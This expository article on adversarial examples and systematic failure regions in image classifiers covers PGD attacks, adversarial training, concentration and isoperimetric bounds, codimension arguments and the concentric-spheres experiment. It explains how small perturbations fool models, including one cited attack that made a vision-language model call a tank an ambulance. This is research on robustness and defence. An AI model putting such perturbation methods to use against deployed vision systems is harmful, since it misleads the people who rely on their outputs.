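# Adversarial examples and systematic failure regions in neural networks: do they share causes?

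## What adversarial examples and systematic failure regions are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a neural network get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. A systematic failure region is a connected set of related inputs on which a network makes errors far more often than it does on average. Research on adversarial examples developed largely around security, and research on systematic failures around auditing models before people rely on them. Whether the two failures share a cause is an open question. Most of the evidence and the standard examples come from image classifiers.

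In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph by shifting every pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People could not see the change, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network built at Google, gave the altered picture a different label. Newer systems still have this weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports the same kind of attack on a system that describes images in words. The attack made the system describe a military tank as an ambulance.

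The other kind of failure occurs on unaltered images. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, found that Google's Inception-v3 network recognised a school bus from the front but not when the bus was flipped over or too close to the camera. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects in random positions and rotations, and for the median object the network was right in 3.09% of poses. They also found real photographs online that had the same effect. Later models do better, but unevenly. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models a choice of two labels for each rotated object, so guessing would score 50%. The best of five image-only networks scored 70.1%, people 98.9%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The test puts networks at some disadvantage, since another network had failed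 on nearly half of the rotated images. On a different task, matching parts of an object between views, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that some current models do substantially worse at extreme viewpoints.

### Terms for a classifier and its errors

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are the colour values of its pixels. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten categories, has 3,072 such values, so each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network computes its label in layers, each a fairly simple function of the layers before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The activations inside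 the network for a given input form a vector called the input's representation. Researchers usually take it from the last layer before the output, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

A classifier divides the whole input space into regions, one or more for each label. Regions with different labels meet at a surface that *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) calls the decision boundary. "Learned boundary" is a clearer name here, because there is also a true boundary, where the correct answer changes. Nobody can write down the true boundary between dogs and wolves in pixel space, so for photographs, researchers use people's judgements instead.

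Where the two boundaries part company, the space between them belongs to the error set: all the inputs that the network classifies wrongly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call this set $E$ and define robustness in terms of it. Suppose $p$ is the distribution from which ordinary inputs come, and $d(x,E)$ the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest error. Two different quantities then describe the same set:

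$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[x\in E]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)\le\epsilon].$$

The expression on the left is the rate of natural errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that nobody altered to cause them. The one on the right is the share of inputs that are errors or have an error within distance $\epsilon$. (For small $\epsilon$, researchers assume that the correct label does not change within this distance.) The two numbers can be very different, because the set of errors can be as thin as a sheet, so that ordinary inputs almost never land on it, and still pass close to nearly every photograph.

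Distance also needs a definition, and two are common. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, which lets all 3,072 values change at once, each by up to eight steps of the 8-bit scale. A usual $\ell_2$ limit is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by half its range or every value by a little over two steps.

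To find adversarial examples within such a limit, researchers mostly use the projected gradient attack, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. Write $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. Each step computes

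$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\bigl(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The attack changes every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest allowed point if it is outside the limit. The attack repeats these steps and succeeds if the network's answer is wrong at the end. A failed attack is only weak evidence that no error exists within the limit, because the gradient may not lead to it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated peaks of the loss.

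Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each one within the limit. In practice, researchers measure it using particular attacks, which may miss some errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* correctly labels 93.6% of unperturbed images and 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 limit. The model therefore labels about 18 of every 100 images correctly when they are unperturbed but incorrectly under attack.

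That model is a product of adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs that an attack generates against its current state. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Bigr],$$

where the inner maximum is the attacker's problem (PGD approximates it) and the outer minimum is ordinary training carried out on the worst inputs the attacker can produce.

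### Contiguous in which space?

A set of inputs $R$ is a candidate for a systematic failure region if $\Pr[x\in E\mid x\in R]$ is far above $\Pr[x\in E]$, by a margin we choose. The region can include inputs the network gets right. For example, a network that is wrong on 5% of all faces and 40% of faces in profile has a failure region at profiles, even though it gets most profiles right.

High error alone does not make a group of inputs a systematic failure region, because any collection of a network's mistakes has an error rate of 100%. The inputs must also belong together. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) describes poor performance on "semantically coherent subsets of the data". In its examples, a network that predicted perceived gender did badly on side views of faces, and a model that rated the tone of product reviews classed reviews in Spanish as negative. Such a group,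 when found in a finite dataset, is called an error slice, and it may be a sample from a larger failure region. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) requires that a slice's average loss exceed the population average by a set threshold, and that the slice be as coherent as possible.

"Connected" and "contiguous" are defined only relative to a chosen space and distance. The school bus's pose has six coordinates, three for position and three for rotation. Turning the bus by ten degrees is a small change in pose space but a large one in pixel space, because the edges of the bus move across the frame and many pixel values change at once. Two different vehicles on their roofs may differ in nearly every pixel and have exactly the same pose. Alcorn and colleagues found that 83% of the poses they sampled led to a wrong label for all 15 of their four-wheeled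 vehicles, so errors on different vehicles occur at the same points in pose space.

Adversarial examples show the opposite pattern. The original and altered pictures are nearly identical in pixel space, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the network's representation can assign them to completely different classes. This complicates the search for failure regions in the representation, which d'Eon and colleagues conduct on the stated assumption that similar inputs tend to have similar representations. The choice of distance within a space also matters. Realistic images occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of all possible images, called the data manifold, and Yu and colleagues argue that distance measured along it captures coherence better than straight-line distance.

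Connectedness carries over from one space to the next, because a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. If the renderer is continuous, or nearly so, a connected range of failing poses produces a connected set of images, which the network then maps to a connected set of representations. The reverse does not hold, since a single compact region of representation space may contain representations of inputs scattered across pixel space.

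A space that depends on the errors can also make unrelated errors contiguous. If its only coordinate is the network's loss, for example, the worst errors all lie next to each other, whatever the inputs show. Contiguity is therefore informative to the extent that the space was chosen independently of the errors. The network's last layer is a doubtful case, because training tends to draw together inputs that receive the same label, whether or not that label is correct.

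### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who say that adversarial examples and systematic failures are "the same problem" may mean that the errors overlap, that they have a common cause, that one method detects both, or that one repair removes both. None of these claims implies another.

The **overlap** claim is that adversarial examples and natural failures lie in the same connected pieces of the error set, in some stated space. They share the error set itself by definition, since it contains every mistake. A continuous path from an adversarial example to a natural failure, with the network wrong at every point, would be evidence for the claim. Ford and colleagues come close to showing this. They describe adversarial errors and errors under random noise as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", and in flat slices through image space they found an error of each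 kind in the same connected piece. But these natural errors came from random noise, so a connection to systematic failures, such as errors on overturned buses, remains to be shown.

Finding adversarial errors and ordinary errors in different places would be evidence against overlap. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report such a difference for an artificial task with a known true boundary. Ordinary test errors tended to lie close to that boundary, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere, and 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared when the attack had to stay on the data manifold. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that the adversarial examples near an image may fill only an exponentially small volume. A region that small can still be connected to a larger one, however, and researchers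 dispute whether isolated pockets exist at all.

Errors on quite different inputs could still have a common cause. Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse. These features would be a common cause only if relying on them also produced the failures on natural inputs. A strong test is to weaken the suspected cause, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see whether both error rates fall. If only one falls, the claim that they share that cause is doubtful. A correlation across existing networks is much weaker evidence, because more data or a larger model might improve both error rates for unrelated reasons.

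Adversarial examples alone may also have more than one cause. Ilyas and colleagues say their findings do not exclude other causes, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports fully or partially verifying five, including the linearity of the model and an excessive number of categories. The defensible claim is probably that the two failures share some important cause, which leaves open how much of each it explains.

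Shared detection means that one detector can catch both adversarial examples and natural errors. The evidence for it would be a detector that researchers tuned on one kind of error and that also separates the other kind from correctly classified inputs, with few enough false alarms to be useful. This would not show that the errors share a cause, because a score computed from a network's activations might flag both merely because both are unusual. A detector that does well on adversarial examples but no better than chance on natural errors would be evidence against shared detection only for that detector, since another could do better.

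The claim of **shared repair** would gain support if adversarial training, with no added examples from a failure region, lowered the error rate inside that region, or if training on the region's own inputs raised robust accuracy. The evidence on how adversarial training affects ordinary accuracy is discouraging. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or similar design and found that the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the test. This does not settle the matter, since a particular failure region can shrink while average accuracy falls.

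Adversarial training also does not bring the learned boundary into line with people's judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but the design nearly guarantees this, because only one classifier in each pair can match a person's choice. The results from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

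Repairs that target natural failures can also work poorly on objects the network wasn't trained on. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the training data, the networks did not generalise well to new objects of the same classes.

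## Two mathematical accounts of why errors lie close to correct inputs

There are two leading mathematical explanations of how a network's errors can be rare among ordinary images and still lie close to most of them. The error-volume account is that, in high-dimensional space, a set of errors that takes up even a small share of a spread-out distribution must lie close to almost everything else in it. The unconstrained-directions account is that realistic images vary in relatively few directions, and the training data doesn't determine how the network behaves in the others.

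### Errors in random noise

Take a correctly classified image $x_0$ with $n$ pixel values, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, counting the original label as correct for every copy. Suppose, to begin with, that the learned boundary is flat. The error set $E$ is then a half-space: everything on the far side of a plane at some distance $r$ from $x_0$. A noisy copy is an error exactly when the noise moves it more than $r$ towards the plane. Movement in that single direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so $\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Rearranging gives

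$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If $\mu$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, regardless of the number of pixels. The total length of the noise, however, grows with the number of pixel values $n$ and is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. Ford and colleagues put it at 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is about 39. The network classifies 99% of noisy copies at that distance correctly, even though the nearest error is about 170 times closer. This is possible because random noise is spread over every direction, so very little of it points toward the nearest error, while an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

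Learned boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues turn to a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It is a relative of the old result that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence. Among all sets with the same probability under Gaussian noise, the half-space has the fewest points close to it. For a noisy copy $x$ and any distance $\epsilon\ge 0$,

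$$\Pr\bigl[d(x,E)\le\epsilon\bigr]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The median distance is the $\epsilon$ at which the left side equals one half. So if $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the error set is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ for any architecture and training method, with equality when the error set is a half-space. In the example above, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ limit on CIFAR-10.

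The limit rises very slowly as the network improves. Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% raises the largest possible median distance from 0.23 to 0.31. To reach 0.5, the network would have to mislabel fewer than three noisy copies in ten million. The networks that Ford and colleagues studied in 2019 had much higher error rates. One that they trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ labelled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures.

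### Why the bound does not cover the clean image

The inequality limits the distance from noisy copies to errors, but attackers usually start from the clean image. That image is a single point, and errors can be close to nearly all of its noisy copies but far from the image itself.

An artificial example shows that a clean image can be much farther from the nearest error than a typical noisy copy is. Suppose a network errs on exactly the 1% of noisy copies with the longest noise, so that the error set is everything outside a large sphere centred on the clean image. In 150,528 dimensions the length of the noise hardly varies. With $\sigma=0.1$, the median length is about 38.8 and the longest 1% begin at about 39.0. The median noisy copy is then about 0.16 from an error, which is within the bound of 0.23, but the clean image is about 39 from the nearest error. A clean image can therefore be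 very robust even if the network errs on 1% of its noisy copies. This is no longer possible if the learned boundary near the image is roughly flat, because the half-space formula then applies to the clean image as well.

Ford and colleagues tested in 2019 whether the boundary is roughly flat, using three classifiers for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the error nearest the clean image. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary predicts from the noise level. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues also attacked a thousand noisy copies of each image and found that the median distance to an error was close to the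 isoperimetric limit, the largest median distance possible given the network's error rate in noise.

Predicted and measured distances match less closely for single images. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.08$ as a miniature poodle, which implies a poodle error at distance 0.246 if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, and a single flat boundary that close would make the model misclassify about 38% of the noisy copies.

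One clear exception is an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, it resisted small $\ell_\infty$ changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary network. At $\sigma=0.3$ it labelled 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues note that the robust network seems to apply a threshold to the pixel values, which removes small changes, and that its boundary is not close to flat.

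### From noise to the whole data distribution

Extending the argument from errors on noisy images to errors on unaltered ones requires a distribution over all images instead of a Gaussian around one of them. Several proofs from 2018 use such a distribution, but each relies on an assumption.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the most general account. It assumes that the data distribution is concentrated, meaning that most inputs lie close to any set that contains at least half of the probability. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of the distribution that can lie farther than $b$ from such a set, let the error set have probability $\mu$, and choose $b_1$ so that $\alpha(b_1)<\mu$. The inputs within $b_1$ of an error then make up at least half of the distribution. If they made up less than half, the remaining inputs would make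 up more than half, so at most $\alpha(b_1)$ of the distribution could lie farther than $b_1$ from them. But the whole error set lies farther than $b_1$ from them, and its probability is larger than $\alpha(b_1)$, a contradiction. Applying concentration again, to the inputs within $b_1$ of an error, shows that for any $b_2$, all but at most $\alpha(b_2)$ of the distribution lies within $b_1+b_2$ of an error.

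In many standard $n$-dimensional spaces where distances run up to about $n$, $\alpha(b)$ shrinks like $e^{-kb^2/n}$ for some constant $k$, so perturbations proportional in size to $\sqrt n$ are enough to reach an error. For example, suppose the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and distance is the number of flipped bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, then by a standard inequality the average string is at most 152 flips from an error, or about 1.5% of its bits. For strings of a million bits, the bound is about 0.15%. The proof covers earlier results on particular distributions as special cases, including the one for data on spheres in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018).

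Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth generator $g$ makes the images from $d$ random Gaussian numbers. Smooth here means that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. If moving the numbers by one unit moves the image by at most $L$, and no label covers more than half of the images, then

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{a change of length}\le\eta\text{ alters the label}\bigr]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

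At $\eta=2L$ the right side is about 0.83. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, so a change of $2L$ is small by comparison when $d$ is large and $L$ is moderate.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, need no generator. They treat images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and assume that the probability density of each class never exceeds some number $U$. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, an image drawn from that class is wrong already, or has an adversarial example within $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$, with probability of at least

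$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

in the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The diagonal of the cube has length $\sqrt n$, so an $\epsilon$ of 10 is a small change to a large picture.

Only some of these theorems connect natural errors to adversarial ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues start from an existing set of errors and conclude that most inputs are close to it. The bounds from Fawzi and colleagues and from Shafahi and colleagues cover any change of label, so they also hold for a classifier that makes no natural errors. If the classifier is perfect, any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the picture's true class. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and argue that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a generator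 that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The proofs are sound, so the dispute is about whether photographs satisfy their assumptions. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that the theoretical papers include no experiments showing that their assumptions hold for real datasets. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Natural pictures of a class may be a tiny fraction of the set of inputs the network assigns to that class. These pictures could all lie far from the set's boundary, even though most of the set's volume is near it.

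The limit on density is much stricter than it looks. Suppose the images of one class used only the lower half of each pixel's range. They would then occupy $2^{-150{,}528}$ of the cube, so $U$ would be at least $2^{150{,}528}$, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues would be empty for every perturbation shorter than about 182, nearly half of the cube's diagonal. The class could still be vulnerable, but the theorem would no longer show it. Real classes probably occupy a far smaller volume, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

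Pal and colleagues, whose result Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise, turned this objection into a theorem. They call a class localized if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. Localization is not enough to guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Pal and colleagues also give a stronger condition that guarantees a robust classifier exists.

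Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real classifiers in 2018. They trained a generator with 100 random inputs on CIFAR-10 and measured how far its images had to move before a classifier changed its answer. According to the bound, a change of 10% of an image's norm is enough for at least a quarter of the images. For an ordinarily trained network, 0.02% was enough, which made it about 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. An adversarially trained network was still 50 times more fragile than required. Part of the gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness, since the bound was only about five times too high when they measured changes in the generator's random inputs. Even so, most of the fragility they measured in pixel space does not follow from the theorem.

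Other groups have estimated concentration directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this research used only small images and did not study the effect of increasing resolution. In 2026 they shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content. As the number of pixels grew, the classes became more localized and their volume shrank exponentially. The concentration theorems require the opposite, so they do not apply here. Yet adversarial examples still became easier to make as the resolution rose, both for standard networks and for networks built to be more robust.

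The finding fits both accounts. If the learned boundary is roughly flat and the error rate in noise stays fixed, the distance to the nearest error also stays fixed while the image vectors get longer, so an attack needs a smaller relative change. If a picture gains pixels but its content stays the same, the number of directions that the content does not use also rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

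They also found that forcing the network to give one particular wrong label takes only a slightly larger perturbation than forcing any error, and that the difference shrinks as resolution rises. The noise formula makes the small difference less surprising. If the region for the chosen label contained a tenth as many noisy copies as all errors together, the distance would grow only from 0.23 to 0.31.

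### Stable under noise, fragile to attack

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* proved in 2023 that adding a lot of random noise and watching for mistakes can be a very poor test for adversarial weakness. Its simplest case is one data point at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$. The share of the ball beyond the boundary is at most $(1-\epsilon^2/\delta^2)^{n/2}$, which falls exponentially with the dimension $n$. For a CIFAR-10 picture and noise of up to ten times the adversarial distance, about one noisy copy in 70 million would be an error.

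The paper then proves that the same pattern holds for whole distributions. Under a mild condition on the data, a linear classifier can be accurate and almost never fail under random noise, yet have a small adversarial perturbation for almost every input. An attacker can find these perturbations from the gradient of the loss, and a single one tends to work on many inputs of the same class. Similar results hold for curved boundaries if they do not bend too sharply away from a plane. The effect depends on a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. If the inputs concentrate near the boundary as the dimension grows, random noise also causes errors.

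Trained networks showed the same pattern. In a set of two-class tasks, gradient attacks succeeded on about 90% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable picture. At up to twice the adversarial distance, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 0.17% of the pictures. That share rose to 2.57% at five times the distance and 40.57% at ten times. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, attacks succeeded on 94.2% of pictures, and random noise at up to ten times the adversarial distance caused errors on 2.5% of those.

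Ford and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because the noise in their CIFAR-10 example is 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error, well outside the range of two to ten. But 40.57% is far more than a single flat boundary could produce. Such a boundary would give each copy a one in 70 million chance of error, so 2,000 copies would almost never contain one. Large noise must therefore reach errors that would not exist if the only boundary were a flat one through the nearest adversarial example, perhaps because the boundary bends towards the image or because the network has other boundaries nearby.

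The two papers differ on the effects of training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it improved adversarial robustness moderately. In the 2023 paper, training with even large noise did not significantly reduce the success of attacks, and it greatly reduced accuracy. The slow growth of the isoperimetric limit may explain why the benefit tends to be small. A network can eliminate nine-tenths of its errors on noisy inputs while the distance to the nearest error increases very little.

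*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) defines the existence of a nearby error separately from an attack's ability to find it. It assigns each point on the data manifold an escape energy, the size of the smallest perturbation that takes the point to the learned boundary by an allowed path. The points with escape energy of at most $\delta$ form an escape set, and the probability of that set is the share of the data that is vulnerable at that size. Huang treats the growth of this set and a particular attack's ability to reach the boundary from the information it receives along the way as separate problems. Isoperimetric inequalities address only the growth of the set. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, so it gives researchers a common language but leaves them to measure actual networks.

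### Directions that the data leave free

The unconstrained-directions account does not rely on natural errors. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a $k$-dimensional manifold in a $d$-dimensional space. The codimension, $d-k$, is the number of independent directions perpendicular to the manifold. In a room, a sheet of paper has codimension one and a thread has codimension two. If CIFAR-10 images had 30 degrees of freedom, an illustrative number, their codimension would be 3,042.

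To resist every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has the full $d$ dimensions even when the manifold has very few. Training data come from the manifold, so a network can fit every possible training example and still be wrong in much of the tube. Increasing the codimension by one adds another direction in which the network can be wrong.

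Suppose, for example, that inputs have 3,072 coordinates, all zero except the first, which is at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. A classifier adds the first coordinate to one-tenth of the sum of the others and answers according to the sign of the total. It classifies every natural input correctly. If an input's first coordinate is 1, an attacker changing only that coordinate needs a change of length 1 to reach the boundary. An attacker who changes all the coordinates needs a change of length only 0.18. The other 3,071 coordinates have no effect on accuracy, but the classifier's use of them brings the boundary more than five times closer.

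The same classifier misclassifies 3.8% of noisy copies of that input at $\sigma=0.1$, because noise pushes inputs off the manifold too. The rule linking noise to nearby errors holds exactly here because the boundary is flat, yet the classifier still makes no natural errors. Ford and colleagues' evidence is therefore about errors in noise, and does not by itself show that natural errors come with adversarial examples.

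High codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to move an input away from the data, but not every learning method is vulnerable to such moves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input the label of the closest training example. If the data lie in a flat subspace, moving an input at right angles to it adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training example. The closest example therefore stays the closest, and the label does not change, however high the codimension.

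Adversarial training is a less efficient way to close off these directions. It covers small balls around individual training examples, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some simple settings these balls leave much of the tube uncovered unless there are very many examples. They also show that no single boundary is best for every measure of perturbation size. For two classes on concentric spheres, the $\ell_2$ distance between the inner sphere and the boundary that is best against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. They conclude that the weakness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network against $\ell_2$ attacks was to be expected and was not a sign of overfitting.

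### Weights that gradient descent never changes

The codimension argument shows that off-manifold errors are possible. A theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, shows that ordinary training produces them in one simple setting. The network has a single hidden layer,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

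and its training data all lie in a flat subspace $P$ with $\ell$ dimensions inside a space with $d$. The sign of $N(x)$ is the network's answer. Each hidden unit $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$, which we can split into a part inside $P$ and a part at right angles to it.

Gradient descent changes $w_i$ by adding multiples of the training examples $x_j$, and the multiple is zero for any example on which the unit is inactive. Every $x_j$ lies in $P$, so every update does too, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its initial value however long training on such data continues. This part also has no effect on the training loss, because its dot product with every training example is zero. Researchers usually start training from random weights, so this part is usually still random when training ends.

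These leftover weights matter as soon as an input leaves $P$. Suppose each coordinate of $w_i$ starts as a random number with variance $1/d$. Near an input in $P$, the steepest slope of the output in directions at right angles to $P$ has a typical squared size of

$$\frac{d-\ell}{d}\sum_{i\ \text{active}}v_i^2.$$

If each $v_i$ is $\pm1/\sqrt m$, half of the units are active, and $\ell$ is small compared with $d$, this comes to about one half, which gives a slope of about 0.7. An output of 1 then falls to zero after a move of about 1.4. If the inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and $d$ is 3,072, that is about 2.5% of an input's length. This estimate ignores units that switch on or off along the way. The proof accounts for them and shows that small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the subspace exist.

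Melamed and colleagues also show two ways to avoid the problem during training. Starting with smaller weights makes the leftover part smaller. Penalizing large weights also helps, because the penalty shrinks every weight a little at each step and fitting the data never makes the leftover part grow back.

Real photographs do not lie in a flat subspace, and a large training set usually varies at least a little in every pixel direction, so gradient descent adjusts the weights in every direction. It probably adjusts them only weakly where the images barely vary. Ford and colleagues also penalized large weights when they trained image networks with added noise, and attacks still found errors close to the networks' inputs. Leftover initial weights are therefore unlikely to fully explain why deep networks have errors close to correct inputs.

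### Opposed predictions about natural errors

If the error-volume account is right, and the data are concentrated enough for it to apply, networks that make fewer natural errors should also have fewer adversarial examples. *Adversarial Spheres* takes this view and concludes that, if such limits on robustness hold for other datasets, a successful defence would require better generalisation. But the theorems only set an upper limit on robustness. Lowering the error rate raises that limit slowly, and a network may still fall short of it. Ford and colleagues use this point to explain why adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy without contradicting the theory, because present networks may still be well below the limit.

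If the unconstrained-directions account is right, natural errors and adversarial examples can each be reduced without reducing the other. In the two-layer network, deleting the leftover weights after training would not change its answer to any input in the subspace, so its natural error rate would stay the same, but perturbations at right angles to the subspace would stop working. The classifier in the 3,072-coordinate example had no natural errors, and an attacker could still fool it.

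In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues separated the two kinds of direction on CIFAR-10 by measuring how far an image had to move to be misclassified, both without restriction and when it had to remain something the generator could produce. The restricted distance was about 30 times the unrestricted one for an ordinary network, and about four times for an adversarially trained network of the same type. The adversarially trained network's unrestricted distance was ten times larger than the ordinary network's, but its restricted distance was only 1.4 times larger, and its error rate on ordinary test pictures was 16.0% rather than 3.9%. Bunzel's 2026 comparison of robust and ordinary models also found a loss of ordinary accuracy. This pattern is expected if adversarial training works mostly on directions that natural images do not use. The 2018 result is a single comparison, and the generator was only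 an approximation to real photographs, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that natural errors and adversarial examples must decrease together.

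## Experiments on synthetic data whose true labels are known

The error-volume account is about errors on inputs that could occur naturally, and the unconstrained-directions account is about errors on inputs that could not. For photographs, nobody can reliably tell these inputs apart. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses and file compression leave small distortions of their own, so a slightly altered photograph may or may not be one that some camera could have produced. The correct labels are uncertain too. One ImageNet picture prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as networks and training sets grow, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people. (The 90% is presumably a projection, since the best model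 in Bunzel's list reaches 75.28%.)

Researchers who generate the data themselves know which inputs are possible and can compute the correct label for each one, but their results may not apply to photographs.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify points in 500-dimensional space by which of two spheres they lie on, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Half of the points lie at distance 1 from the origin and half at distance 1.3. The two spheres are the data manifold, and they never touch, so the label of every possible input is certain.

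The main network had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million different points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The researchers then modified PGD to rescale the point to its original length after each step, so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. This attack found errors. On the inner sphere, they were on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network's errors were therefore possible inputs that were close to most of the sphere but far too rare to turn up in a test of 20 million points.

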